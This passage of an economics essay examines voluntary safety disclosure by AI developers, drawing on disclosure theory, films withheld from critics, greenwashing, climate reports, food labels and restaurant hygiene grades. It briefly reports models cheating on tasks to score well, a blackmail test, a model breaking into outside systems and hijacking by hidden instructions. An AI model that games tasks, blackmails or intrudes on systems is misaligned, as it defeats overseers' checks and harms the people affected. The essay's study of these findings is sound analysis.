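Receivers who got feedback eventually learned to interpret silence almost correctly. In the first 15 rounds, they guessed 2.2 after silence, when the true average was 1.9. In the last 15, they guessed 1.50, when the true average was 1.46. Players who got no feedback and kept the same role throughout were off by about half a point at both the beginning and the end.

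General statistics were less useful than personal feedback. After the 45 rounds, some players saw how often senders in their session had reported each number, then played five more rounds, but their guesses did not improve. An earlier summary of the research, published on VoxEU, a website where economists explain their work, had described such statistics as effective, but the revised paper did not confirm this.

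The excess trust appeared again with ten secret numbers instead of five, and Jin and colleagues found an error of almost the same size among 212 people at New York University. Professional readers of system cards may reason better than students do. But the students knew that a number existed and that the sender had chosen to hide it, whereas most people don't know whether an AI developer has a result that it chose not to disclose.

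### How trusting readers change the threshold

Take the developers with grades spread evenly from 0 to 100, and let disclosure be free. Suppose a share n of buyers treat a silent model as average, worth $50, while the rest work out the true average of the silent pool. If the price is the average of what buyers would pay, the threshold t must satisfy

t = 50n + (1 − n)(t/2), which gives t = 100n/(1 + n)

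If a quarter of buyers are trusting, the 20% of developers whose models are worth the least stay silent. Their models sell for $20 but are worth $10 on average. If every buyer is trusting, the lowest half of developers stay silent, and their models sell for $50.

A disclosure cost of $10 also kept the lowest 20% silent, so an outsider cannot tell from the number of silent developers whether the cause is a disclosure cost or trusting buyers. With a disclosure cost, buyers paid silent developers what their models were worth on average. Trusting buyers overpay them by $10 per sale, which gives these developers a reason to keep buyers from learning what silence implies.

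### Films withheld from critics

Film studios usually show films to critics before release, but they sometimes withhold those they expect critics to dislike. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) examined 1,303 widely released films and found that those withheld from critics earned 10% to 30% more at the American box office than similar films. If audiences had drawn the right conclusion from the missing reviews, the withheld films should not have earned more.

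People who saw the withheld films also seem to have been disappointed. In a follow-up paper, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013) reported that fans rated these films about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than comparable films that critics had seen in advance. The box-office premium for withheld films was smaller abroad, where films often opened after American reviews had appeared.

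Their explanation is that people stop reasoning too soon. A filmgoer who ignores the studio's motives expects a withheld film to be average, say 50 out of 100. One who takes a single step of reasoning realises that studios would hide anything below 50, and expects 25. Few go much further, although the unraveling argument depends on everyone continuing until they expect zero.

Studios choose which films to withhold, so the premium may partly reflect the kind of film they choose. All the withheld films scored under 67 with critics, so the effect of withholding a good film is unknown. The premium was also not statistically significant before 2006. Brown and colleagues tested one rival explanation, that studios withhold bad films with unusually good trailers. If that were true, we would expect studios to advertise those films heavily, but heavy advertising was associated with a smaller premium.

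Studios withheld about 6% of the sampled films from critics between 2000 and 2005 and about 18% between 2006 and 2009. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios learned faster than audiences. A studio sees how much each withheld film earns, but a disappointed filmgoer may never find out that critics had not seen the film.

### Whether people act on what developers disclose

Unraveling also requires buyers to reward proof once they have it. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Life Gives You AI* with a simulated market for AI systems. Each of 330 participants made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

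Participants faced a pool with three, six or nine bad systems. Some saw no information about quality. Others saw each system's accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the bad ones. A final group, which faced nine bad systems, saw a second score that identified the good one with certainty.

| Bad systems in ten | Chance that a system with a high score is good | Extra correct answers per ten decisions from showing the score |
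|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 67% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 25% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

The scores helped people avoid low-scoring systems, and this almost offset the effect of doubling the number of bad systems from three to six. The scores did not make people delegate more often.

Participants who saw no scores learned little about the market, although they found out after every decision whether it was right. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. The pool changed after each decision, so participants could infer little about the next system from one bad experience. Feedback worked better in the number game, where receivers could see exactly how they had misread silence.

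With full information, participants delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although the good system was right nine times in ten and most participants could not have matched its accuracy. They gave up about five correct answers in 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people overrate their own judgement, want to stay in control, or still distrust AI after seeing the evidence. The group had only 30 people, and each correct answer earned them 10 pence, so the exact figure may not apply to a company choosing a model.

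No seller in this experiment decided whether to disclose, so the experiment does not test how people interpret silence. But its results suggest that proof of quality brings a developer less business than the theory assumes, so a smaller disclosure cost would be enough to deter the developer from disclosing.

### Missing and late system cards

Several AI models released in 2025 came out without a model card or system card, which gave audiences a chance to react to the silence. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a short model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. In July, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 without a card, then published one in August.

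Specialists noticed quickly. Journalists and policy researchers criticised Google within weeks, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI within days. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of breaking a promise about safety reporting.

The missing cards mostly caused the three companies embarrassment. There is no good evidence that any of them lost customers as a result, though a small loss would be hard to detect. Criticism may have led Google and xAI to publish their later cards sooner, but both might have published them anyway.

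The critics resemble the receivers who discounted silence correctly, while most customers, if they noticed the missing card at all, probably resemble those who didn't. OpenAI's explanation shows why noticing may not be enough. Readers can't draw a conclusion from the missing card unless they know whether GPT-4.1 was the kind of model that should have one.

By 2026 the gaps were often in what developers had published. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, criticised xAI for "gaping holes" in its dangerous-capability tests, including a lack of data on AI research and development. It found that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had not published a safety framework.

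### Risks that give no feedback

Jin and colleagues expect voluntary disclosure to work best for qualities that buyers discover immediately, such as whether a cereal is crunchy, and less well for qualities they don't, such as whether a restaurant's kitchen is clean. AI products have both kinds of quality. A programmer soon finds out if a model writes bad code, but customers rarely learn what a model has helped other people do.

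Readers can learn very little about a model's safety from years without a disaster. Suppose a dangerous model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a safe one has a 0.1% chance. A reader who starts out thinking a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe should, after ten years without a catastrophe, put the chance that it is safe at only 55%. A reader who was too trusting at the start would have no reason to change her mind.

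Less serious incidents give readers some feedback. When Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that a model had broken into outside systems in January, anyone who had assumed from eight months of silence that nothing had happened could see they were wrong. But the receivers in the laboratory improved after dozens of immediate corrections, while readers of AI safety reports have had only a handful, which came months late and mostly concerned events far milder than a catastrophe.

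### Indexes that make silence visible

An index can leave readers with less to work out by listing what developers should publish and marking what is missing. In the example with free disclosure, cutting the share of trusting buyers from 25% to 10% would shrink the silent group from 20% of developers to 9%. The laboratory result on general statistics is a reason for caution, but readers have to infer less from an index, which grades particular companies, than from a table of how often low numbers go unreported.

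The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores how much companies publish about their main models, including their training data, computing power and use after release. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score was 40 out of 100 in 2025, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle. The researchers had added criteria and companies, so the fall does not show that any one developer became more secretive.

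The AI Safety Index covers more than disclosure. Seven outside experts grade companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and the index averages their grades. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where 4 is an A, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, grades for information sharing ranged from B+ to D−, and the best grade for existential safety, which concerns preparation for the most extreme risks, was D+. A reader who saw only the overall grades would not learn that even the leading companies did poorly on existential safety.

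The reviewers rely largely on public documents, along with a survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that five companies had taken part in the survey for the first time, so the index has prompted some disclosure. Five of nine companies responded in 2026. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) lists Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI as the four that did not, and these include all three companies with failing grades. Those grades may therefore partly reflect the companies' silence, which would be too harsh on a developer that stayed quiet because disclosure was costly.

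Critics also object that such indexes reward documents more than safety. The Transparency Index is not meant to measure safety, and a company could score well by describing a dangerous model in detail. The Safety Index uses some benchmark results, but it also advises companies on how to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort", and its first recommendation to four of them is to publish a framework. Publishing a framework helps readers notice missing results later, but writing one does not make a model safer. The Future of Life Institute itself calls stated commitments an unreliable proxy for what companies do. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) points out that Anthropic ranked first while facing questions about whether the American military had used its technology in a strike that hit a girls' school in Iran.

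Tests of the models themselves offer a partial check on the grades. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker by the AI safety startup Gray Swan that measures, among other things, how often models cheat to score well on a task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, two of Anthropic's models 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9%. These results roughly fit the companies' Safety Index grades. But Gemini 3.8 Flash, from third-placed Google DeepMind, cheated 62.8% of the time, while the company's Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest of all the models to hijack with hidden instructions. A company's grade is therefore a poor guide to how any one of its models will behave.

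## Comparing AI safety reports with voluntary sustainability reports

Companies began publishing reports on their environmental impact in 1989, and these reports resemble AI safety reports in several ways. Most of the harm from a power station's emissions falls on people who neither own it nor buy from it. Investors, customers, campaigners and officials all read the reports, and where no law prescribes the contents, the company largely decides what to include. Sustainability reports have a longer record, and researchers can often compare what companies reported about their emissions with what they did.

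### Publishing the good half

Greenwashing means publishing good news about a company's environmental or social record while withholding the bad, so that the company looks better than it is. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) gives the example of Royal Caribbean, which advertised its advanced wastewater treatment but had installed it on only three of its 26 cruise ships, the ones that sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest. The claim was true but incomplete, which makes greenwashing a kind of selective reporting.

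Lyon and Maxwell model a company with two activities, each of which may turn out well or badly. The company may not know both results when it reports, and outsiders cannot tell how much it knows. It can withhold a result but cannot fake one. Campaigners sometimes investigate a company that publishes only one good result, and they punish it if they find that it was hiding a bad one. They do not punish it for having a bad result or for publishing nothing.

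Suppose the activities are two factories, and investors will pay $10 million for each clean one and nothing for a dirty one. By the time the company reports, it has a 50% chance of knowing whether each factory is clean. In this case, it has learned that one is clean and the other is dirty. If it reports only the clean one, campaigners have a 40% chance of exposing the company, which would cost it $10 million, so the expected penalty is $4 million.

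The best choice depends on the company's reputation, which is the probability investors assign, before reading the report, to any given factory being clean. The table shows what the company would be worth in millions of dollars, after subtracting the expected penalty, if investors understood how a company with its reputation behaves.

| Chance that a factory is clean | Report both results | Report only the clean factory | Report nothing | Best choice |
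|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.0 | 8.0 | 2.2 | Report both |
| 60% | 10.0 | 10.3 | 8.6 | Report only the clean factory |
| 90% | 10.0 | 15.0 | 15.5 | Report nothing |

Investors already expect the worst of the first company, so it gains a lot by proving that one factory is clean and loses little by admitting that the other is dirty. They assume that both of the third company's factories are probably clean, so one good result would barely change their view and isn't worth the risk of exposure. The middle company gains enough from a good result to take that risk.

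Without campaigners, all three companies would report only the clean factory. If the expected penalty rose to $10 million, none of them would, because $10 million is the most that hiding a bad result could ever gain. Each company would then report both results if its chance r of a clean factory was low enough, and otherwise say nothing. Lyon and Maxwell show that the dividing line is

r = 1 / (2 − θ)

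where θ is the chance that the company knows any one result. With θ at 50%, the line is at 67%. The stronger threat therefore pushes the 60% company into full disclosure, but the 90% company still says nothing.

The line moves up when companies know more about themselves. If θ were 90%, the line would be at 91%, and even the 90% company would report both results, because investors would no longer believe that it might not know them. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that governments have a reason to encourage environmental management systems, which track a company's impacts. In their model, no company would adopt such a system voluntarily, because doing so would make it harder to claim ignorance. They cite evidence that many American firms avoided one international standard for these systems to limit public access to internal information.

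Applied to AI, the model suggests that a developer with a good reputation for safety has the most to lose by publishing mixed results, and that campaigns against partial reports could make it publish less. Such campaigns should work better when everyone knows that the developer has run the tests. They also have to penalize developers for withholding results. The backlash against Anthropic's blackmail test instead penalized the company for publishing a bad result, which gives developers a reason to withhold bad results in future.

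Some evidence from other industries fits the model. Lyon and Maxwell cite a study of companies facing shareholder resolutions on the environment, which found that those in sensitive industries, such as oil and utilities, were more likely to respond by disclosing their emissions to investors. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space their annual reports gave to environmental matters. Only Exxon had to tell its shareholders about the spill. The extra space may not have made its rivals' reports more candid, though, since they may have used it to reassure readers.

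### How much of the damage a report covers

A long report can leave out the facts that matter most. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis and Toffel measured this for 4,750 listed companies based in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. They used data from Trucost, a research firm that estimates which pollutants each company produces and how much damage each pollutant does.

In one of their examples, a railway company produces 27 pollutants and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%. But those 22 account for only 51% of the damage it does. Its score for selective disclosure is the difference, 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A company that published figures for only its most harmful pollutants would have a score below zero.

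Companies that did more environmental damage were less selective. A one-standard-deviation increase in damage went with a score about 0.1 lower, or nearly half a standard deviation. Marquis and Toffel attribute this to scrutiny, since campaigners watch the worst polluters most closely. As their explanation predicts, the pattern was stronger in countries with more environmental groups per person and in countries with stronger civil liberties. But neither condition made companies in general less selective.

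Companies listed on a foreign exchange, where they often face stricter reporting rules, scored −0.11 on average, compared with −0.05 for the rest. Both figures are below zero, so companies typically disclosed a larger share of their damage than of their pollutants. But a company can score below zero while disclosing little. A steelmaker that published only its greenhouse gas emissions would do so, because those emissions do most of the damage in its industry.

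The study's main result is weakened by its measure of environmental performance. Trucost estimated damage from each company's revenue in different industries, so "worse environmental performance" partly means being a large company in a dirty industry. The study controls for sales and industry, but it provides less evidence on whether a steelmaker with unusually dirty furnaces is more candid than its competitors.

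The same calculation could be useful for system cards. Suppose a developer's framework lists ten tests and the card reports eight, but the two missing tests cover risks that make up 60% of the expected harm. The score would be 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, which is worse than the railway's. The weights are hard to find, though. Economists have estimated the cost of a ton of carbon dioxide, but there is no agreed figure for the harm from a model that hides its reasoning.

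### Vague promises and unanswered questions

Companies can also fill a report with statements that commit them to little. In 2017 the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) recommended that companies report on governance, risk management, strategy, and metrics and targets. Investors most need the information on strategy and on metrics and targets, because it shows how exposed a company is and what it plans to do.

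In *Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, Bingler, Kraus and Leippold trained a language model to find climate information in the annual reports of more than 800 companies that had endorsed the recommendations. Between 2017 and 2020 the amount of this information rose by only about 1.9 percentage points, mostly in governance and risk management. Outside energy and utilities, companies said particularly little about strategy or metrics and targets. Some companies may merely have put already published information under the new headings.

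The later study *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) covered companies in the MSCI World share index. It measured the share of each company's climate commitments that were vague. For example, a promise to "work towards a greener future" would count as vague, but a promise to cut emissions by 30% by a certain year would not. A report with six vague commitments out of ten would give the company a score of 0.6.

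The study used 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020. In slides on it, Bingler and colleagues report that companies endorsing the TCFD scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher than others, meaning their commitments were slightly vaguer. Companies that large investors had singled out for pressure through the Climate Action 100+ initiative scored 0.04 to 0.06 lower. Companies that received bad publicity about the environment tended to make vaguer commitments.

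It is less certain whether vague promises indicate worse behaviour. Companies with vaguer commitments did not increase their emissions more than others over the whole period, but they did from 2017 to 2020, at least when the count included emissions by suppliers and customers. This is only a correlation, and the link with the TCFD was also weaker in those years. The results on investor pressure are more encouraging. They suggest that companies disclose better information when an audience asks them specific questions individually than in response to a general set of recommendations. But the investors chose which companies to press, so the difference may have other causes.

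*Voluntary disclosures of emissions by US firms* (Stanny, 2013) examined how S&P 500 companies responded to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a survey of companies' emissions conducted for investors. Between 2006 and 2008, many companies answered the questionnaire without disclosing how much they emitted or how they measured it. Counting responses would therefore have overstated how open these companies were.

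### Whether voluntary reporters pollute less

If companies disclosed because they had good results, cleaner companies would disclose more. Lyon and Maxwell describe two studies of toxic emissions that found dirtier companies disclosed more, and a third that found cleaner companies did.

In their model, cleaner companies can disclose more or less than dirtier ones. For example, if companies have two factories, an even chance of knowing each factory's result, and an expected penalty of at least $10 million, a company with a 60% chance that each factory is clean publishes 0.72 results on average. One with a 70% chance publishes only 0.60, because it publishes nothing when its results are mixed. One with a 90% chance publishes 0.86, because it more often has only good news. A researcher's findings could therefore depend on which companies were in the sample and how much pressure they faced.

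The clearest evidence of misleading reports comes from the US Department of Energy's voluntary register of greenhouse gas reductions. *Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared the reductions that companies reported with their actual emissions. Electricity companies on the register reported reductions between 1995 and 2003, but their emissions rose, while emissions from companies not on the register fell.

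The rules allowed a company to report on single projects instead of its whole business, so it could claim credit for one improved plant while its other plants polluted more. The University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* reports that emissions rose at about 60% of the participating companies. We can't conclude that joining the register caused the increase, because a growing company might have had more emissions to explain, and so more reason to join. But anyone who took participation as a sign of falling emissions would have been wrong about most of the companies.

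Companies also publish bad news about their environmental record, as *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* (2024) points out, and greenwashing can backfire if people think it is untruthful. The evidence therefore supports asking what part of the business a favourable figure covers, but not dismissing every voluntary report.

Sustainability raters often disagree about which companies are better. Marquis and Toffel observe that most rating agencies pick indicators to suit their own culture, ideology or market position. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared six raters in 2022 and found that the correlation between two raters' scores averaged 0.54. More than half of the disagreement came from measuring the same thing in different ways, so agreeing on what to rate would have left most of it in place. An index of AI developers faces the same problem. The AI Safety Index averages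 several experts' grades, which hides their disagreement from anyone who sees only the average.

### What compulsory emissions reports changed

Since 2011, American facilities that emit at least 25,000 tons of greenhouse gases a year have had to report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency checks the data and publishes them online, where anyone can look up a single plant. The program covers about 8,000 facilities, which produce roughly half of the country's emissions. It does not require any of them to emit less.

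Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, studied its effect on power plants. Other government data already covered plants both above and below the threshold, so the researchers could compare how the two groups changed after the program began. They used 16,075 yearly observations of plants that burned coal, oil or gas, from 2004 to 2018.

Plants that had to report cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity by 7% relative to the others. The cut was 10% at plants owned by listed companies and 11% at those owned by S&P 500 companies, which suggests that shareholder pressure contributed. The old data had also been public, but were hard to find and use. The effect therefore came from making the information prominent and easy to compare, and the study does not show what happens when companies reveal completely new information.

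Some companies owned plants on both sides of the threshold. They reduced emission rates at the plants that had to report, but rates at their smaller plants rose by between 25% and 56%. Total emissions could still fall, because the smaller plants emit less. Suppose a company's large plant emits 1 million tons and its small one emits 20,000. If output stays the same, a 7% cut at the large plant removes 70,000 tons and a 50% rise at the small one adds 10,000. But if the company also moved production to the small plant, its total emissions would fall by less. The rise at the smaller plants also makes the 7% figure harder to interpret, because plants below the threshold were the comparison group and an increase there makes the reporting plants look better. The study is a working paper that had not been peer reviewed.

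Yang and colleagues also summarize research on a British rule that requires companies to report their carbon emissions. One study compared sites owned by companies incorporated in Britain with sites owned by other companies, and found that the first group cut its emissions significantly after the rule took effect. Another found that companies that had already been reporting voluntarily made further cuts once reporting became compulsory. This is surprising if the rule only revealed what companies had been hiding, because these companies were already reporting their emissions. The rule may have made their figures easier to compare with those of competitors.

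French data fit the idea that compulsory reports also contain more of what investors need. France has required large financial institutions to report climate risks in detail since 2016. Bingler and colleagues found that by 2020 French companies disclosed more overall than companies elsewhere, particularly on strategy and on metrics and targets. Because this compares one country with the rest, the difference may have other causes.

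Christensen, Hail and Leuz reviewed the wider research in 2021 and were more cautious about sustainability rules in general. They found that requiring disclosure could improve information and change how companies behave, but that much would depend on how specific the standards were and whether they were enforced. Standards for reporting carbon dioxide emissions are easy to make specific and to enforce. Companies have more room for empty language on subjects such as how they treat their suppliers' workers.

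The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which took effect in 2023, was meant to make about 50,000 companies publish independently checked reports on their effects on people and the environment. The largest listed companies began reporting in 2025. That year the EU postponed most other companies' first reports by two years, and amendments adopted in early 2026 limited the requirement to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual sales. Most of the companies originally covered will therefore never have to report. Supporters of the cuts wanted to reduce the cost to business, and AI developers can make the same argument about safety reports.

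### How far the comparison holds for AI

A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever plant emits it, so readers can add up a company's reported emissions and compare them with a competitor's. AI safety has no such common unit. Even for a single capability, METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring rule. A law that only required developers to publish more would not make their reports comparable in the way the American program made emissions comparable.

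Outsiders can also check a company's emissions without its cooperation. Kim and Lyon could detect greenwashing in the voluntary register only because they had separate data on each company's emissions. The nearest equivalent for AI is an outside evaluation, but evaluators need the developer's help to test an unreleased model. Similar greenwashing would be much harder to detect in AI reports, so the lack of a similar scandal is weak evidence that the reports are complete.

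A power plant produces emissions every year, so a reader can see whether they fell after the company promised to reduce them. The worst harms from AI may be rare or may never have happened. Researchers could measure whether a disclosure law led developers to test more or reduced the number of known incidents, but they could not observe whether it reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

There are also far fewer frontier developers than power plants. Yang and colleagues needed thousands of observations to detect a 7% change, and nobody could detect a change that small with nine companies. But with so few developers, specialists can read every system card closely and ask each developer about what is missing. The climate results suggest that this targeted pressure may work better than general recommendations.

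Finally, AI changes faster. A power plant runs for decades, so last year's emissions figure is still a fair guide to this year's. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra in about five months of 2026. GPT-6 Astra came between them, and an annual report would not have covered it until customers had moved on to its successor. AI developers therefore have to report with each important model, or more often if they are using unreleased models themselves.

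### The Hiroshima reports

The nearest AI counterpart to a voluntary sustainability report comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023. The process produced a code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire in which these organizations can describe how they follow the code. The OECD published the first answers that April, from participants including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

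The questionnaire has seven parts:

- how the organization identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages risks and protects its information
- what it publishes about its systems
- how it governs itself and handles incidents
- how it marks AI-generated content
- what safety research it pays for
- how its work serves wider human interests

The answers mostly describe policies and procedures. For instance, a company might explain that it hires outside experts to attack its models before release, without saying how often they succeeded.

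An OECD analysis of 20 early submissions found that organizations evaluated risk with a range of methods, including technical tests and adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave. Large technology companies tended to have more developed practices than smaller organizations, and few organizations besides these companies used tools such as watermarks to mark AI-generated content. The submissions are self-reported, so these differences may partly reflect how well each organization describes its work.

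In the TCFD's terms, the submissions are strongest on governance and risk management and weakest on metrics, the same imbalance that Bingler and colleagues found in climate reports. They also resemble the answers Stanny studied, from companies that responded but left out the most important figure. The common questions still let a reader compare two companies' answers on incident handling, which is difficult with system cards because each is organized differently. But the submissions describe organizations as a whole, so a system card remains the better source on whether a particular model is dangerous.

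### Safetywashing

In 2024, Ren and colleagues adapted the idea of greenwashing to describe a problem with AI safety benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting an improvement in a model's general ability as an improvement in its safety. A developer can do this without hiding anything or intending to mislead if its safety benchmark mostly measures general ability.

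To find such benchmarks, they gave each of many models a single score for general capability, based on tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with it. With a correlation of 0.9, differences in capability would account for 81% of the variation in safety results (0.9² = 0.81). Making a model more capable by any means would then usually raise its safety score too.

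Scores on many popular safety benchmarks rose closely with capability, including scores on a well-known test of truthfulness. Others did not, and more capable models did worse on tests of whether they lacked knowledge useful for making weapons. The choice of measure could matter as much as the subject. For example, calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, also depends on how many answers a model gets right. Lower Brier scores are better, and they fell almost in step as capability rose. A measure based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy was barely related to capability.

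A safety score that is highly correlated with a model's general abilities can still be accurate and useful. A hospital, for example, is better off with a model that makes fewer factual errors, whatever the reason. But the result is misleading when a developer offers it as evidence that its safety work is keeping up with its models' abilities, because the score would probably have risen without any safety work.

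Some kinds of safety can get worse as models become more capable, as the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol and the weaker jailbreak resistance of the GPT-6.2 models show. A good result in one of these areas is therefore better evidence of a developer's safety work than a rising truthfulness score.

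## Learning from products whose disclosure became compulsory

When a rule makes disclosure compulsory, researchers can see what silent firms had been withholding and whether anyone acts differently once they know it. The best-known cases come from food and medicine, where the person who reads the label or grade also bears the harm.

### Salad dressings without labels

American food makers could choose whether to print a nutrition label until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act required one on most foods. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, studied salad dressings using label information and supermarket scanner data from before and after the change.

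Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the higher-fat ones did not. Unraveling had started with the best products, as the theory predicts, but it had stopped early. The unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat content, and Mathios found that those with the most fat lost significant sales once their makers had to disclose it.

The fall in sales of the fattest dressings does not prove that shoppers had been naive. Suppose four unlabelled dressings contained 8, 12, 16 and 20 grams of fat per serving, and shoppers correctly expected an average of 14. Labels would still hurt the two fattest dressings, because shoppers had assumed each contained the average amount. If shoppers had naively expected only 10 grams, labels would hurt three of the four.

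It is harder to explain why the maker of a dressing with 8 grams of fat would have left it unlabelled, since labels were cheap and credible. Perhaps many people who buy a rich dressing don't care about fat, so its maker had little to gain from a label. In any case, the unlabelled dressings had more fat on average than the labelled ones but varied widely, and the law helped mainly by letting shoppers tell them apart.

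Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff note in *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?* that compulsory labels may at first affect what manufacturers produce more than what consumers choose.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began giving every restaurant a grade card at its next hygiene inspection. Scores of 90 to 100 earned an A, scores in the 80s a B, and scores in the 70s a C. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but restaurants had not posted the results in their windows. Each city in the county could decide whether to make restaurants display the card, so for some months posting was compulsory in some places and voluntary in others.

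Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied hygiene grade cards at 13,544 restaurants in Los Angeles County from 1996 to 1998, using inspection records and confidential sales tax data. Average hygiene scores rose from about 75 to 90, but the county had also changed its scoring rules twice. After accounting for those changes, they estimated that compulsory cards raised scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, and voluntary cards by 3.25 points.

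Customers responded too. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. With compulsory cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. It rose by 0.7% at those with a B and fell by 1% at those with a C.

Where posting was voluntary, an A raised revenue by only 3.3%, and restaurants with a B or C did not do significantly worse than those with an A. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers took a missing card to mean that the inspector had not come yet. This is the innocent explanation for silence in Dye's model, and it meant that restaurants could conceal poor grades by not posting their cards. Compulsory posting prevented this as soon as a restaurant had its card.

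The small gap in scores between voluntary and compulsory posting is weak evidence that a standard format is enough without compulsion. Most cities adopted the compulsory rule within a year, and restaurants may have cleaned up in anticipation. Jin and Leslie warn against treating the result as strong evidence either way. A later case is less encouraging for voluntary posting. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade in Maricopa County, Arizona, which introduced voluntary grade cards in 2011. According to the American Economic Association's summary, many of the restaurants that did not post their grades were among the best.

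Another problem with the Los Angeles scores was that an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90 once the cards arrived. Some restaurants may have aimed for 90 because it was the minimum for an A and they gained nothing by scoring higher. Jin and Leslie thought it more plausible that inspectors were overlooking a violation to spare restaurants that would otherwise have got 89. That raised the possibility that kitchens had not become cleaner at all.

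### Whether fewer people fell ill

Jin and Leslie relied mainly on hospital records. Comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, they estimated that compulsory restaurant grade cards cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the illness result in 61% of the grading debates it identified.

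Ho and colleagues reproduced the estimate, but it did not hold when they added more years of data. Southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently because of contamination at a single large egg ranch. The outbreak peaked around 1994, just before the original data began, and egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety procedures. In Los Angeles, reported salmonella cases had already fallen from 25.2 per 100,000 people in 1994 to 20.0 in 1997, before any restaurant had a card. In 1998 they fell by another 20% there and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

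In the most telling check, a placebo test, Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading policy at the time, and found the same "effect". The effect disappeared when they compared Los Angeles with those counties using a corrected model.

The correction concerned a second comparison, between foodborne illness and other digestive disorders. The original model assumed that both followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, although one was falling and the other rising. Correcting this alone made the estimated fall smaller but did not eliminate it when Los Angeles was compared with the whole of California. Eliminating it required either using the better comparison group or adding campylobacter, another common foodborne infection.

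Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions had still fallen relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the Los Angeles rule might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties.

In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) gave good reasons to doubt this. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and the decline began four years before the cards were introduced. Inspectors also needed months to reach the county's roughly 20,000 restaurants, so any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually. But in the original model, the effect is the same size across the region in the first quarter of 1998. The outbreak is the more likely explanation.

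Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so those still stand. But without the hospital data, there is less reason to think higher scores meant cleaner kitchens. The best remaining evidence is that restaurants lost fewer points for faults in the building, such as poor ventilation or walls in bad repair, which an inspector would find harder to ignore. Restaurants probably improved somewhat, but nobody has shown that the improvement made people healthier.

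### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

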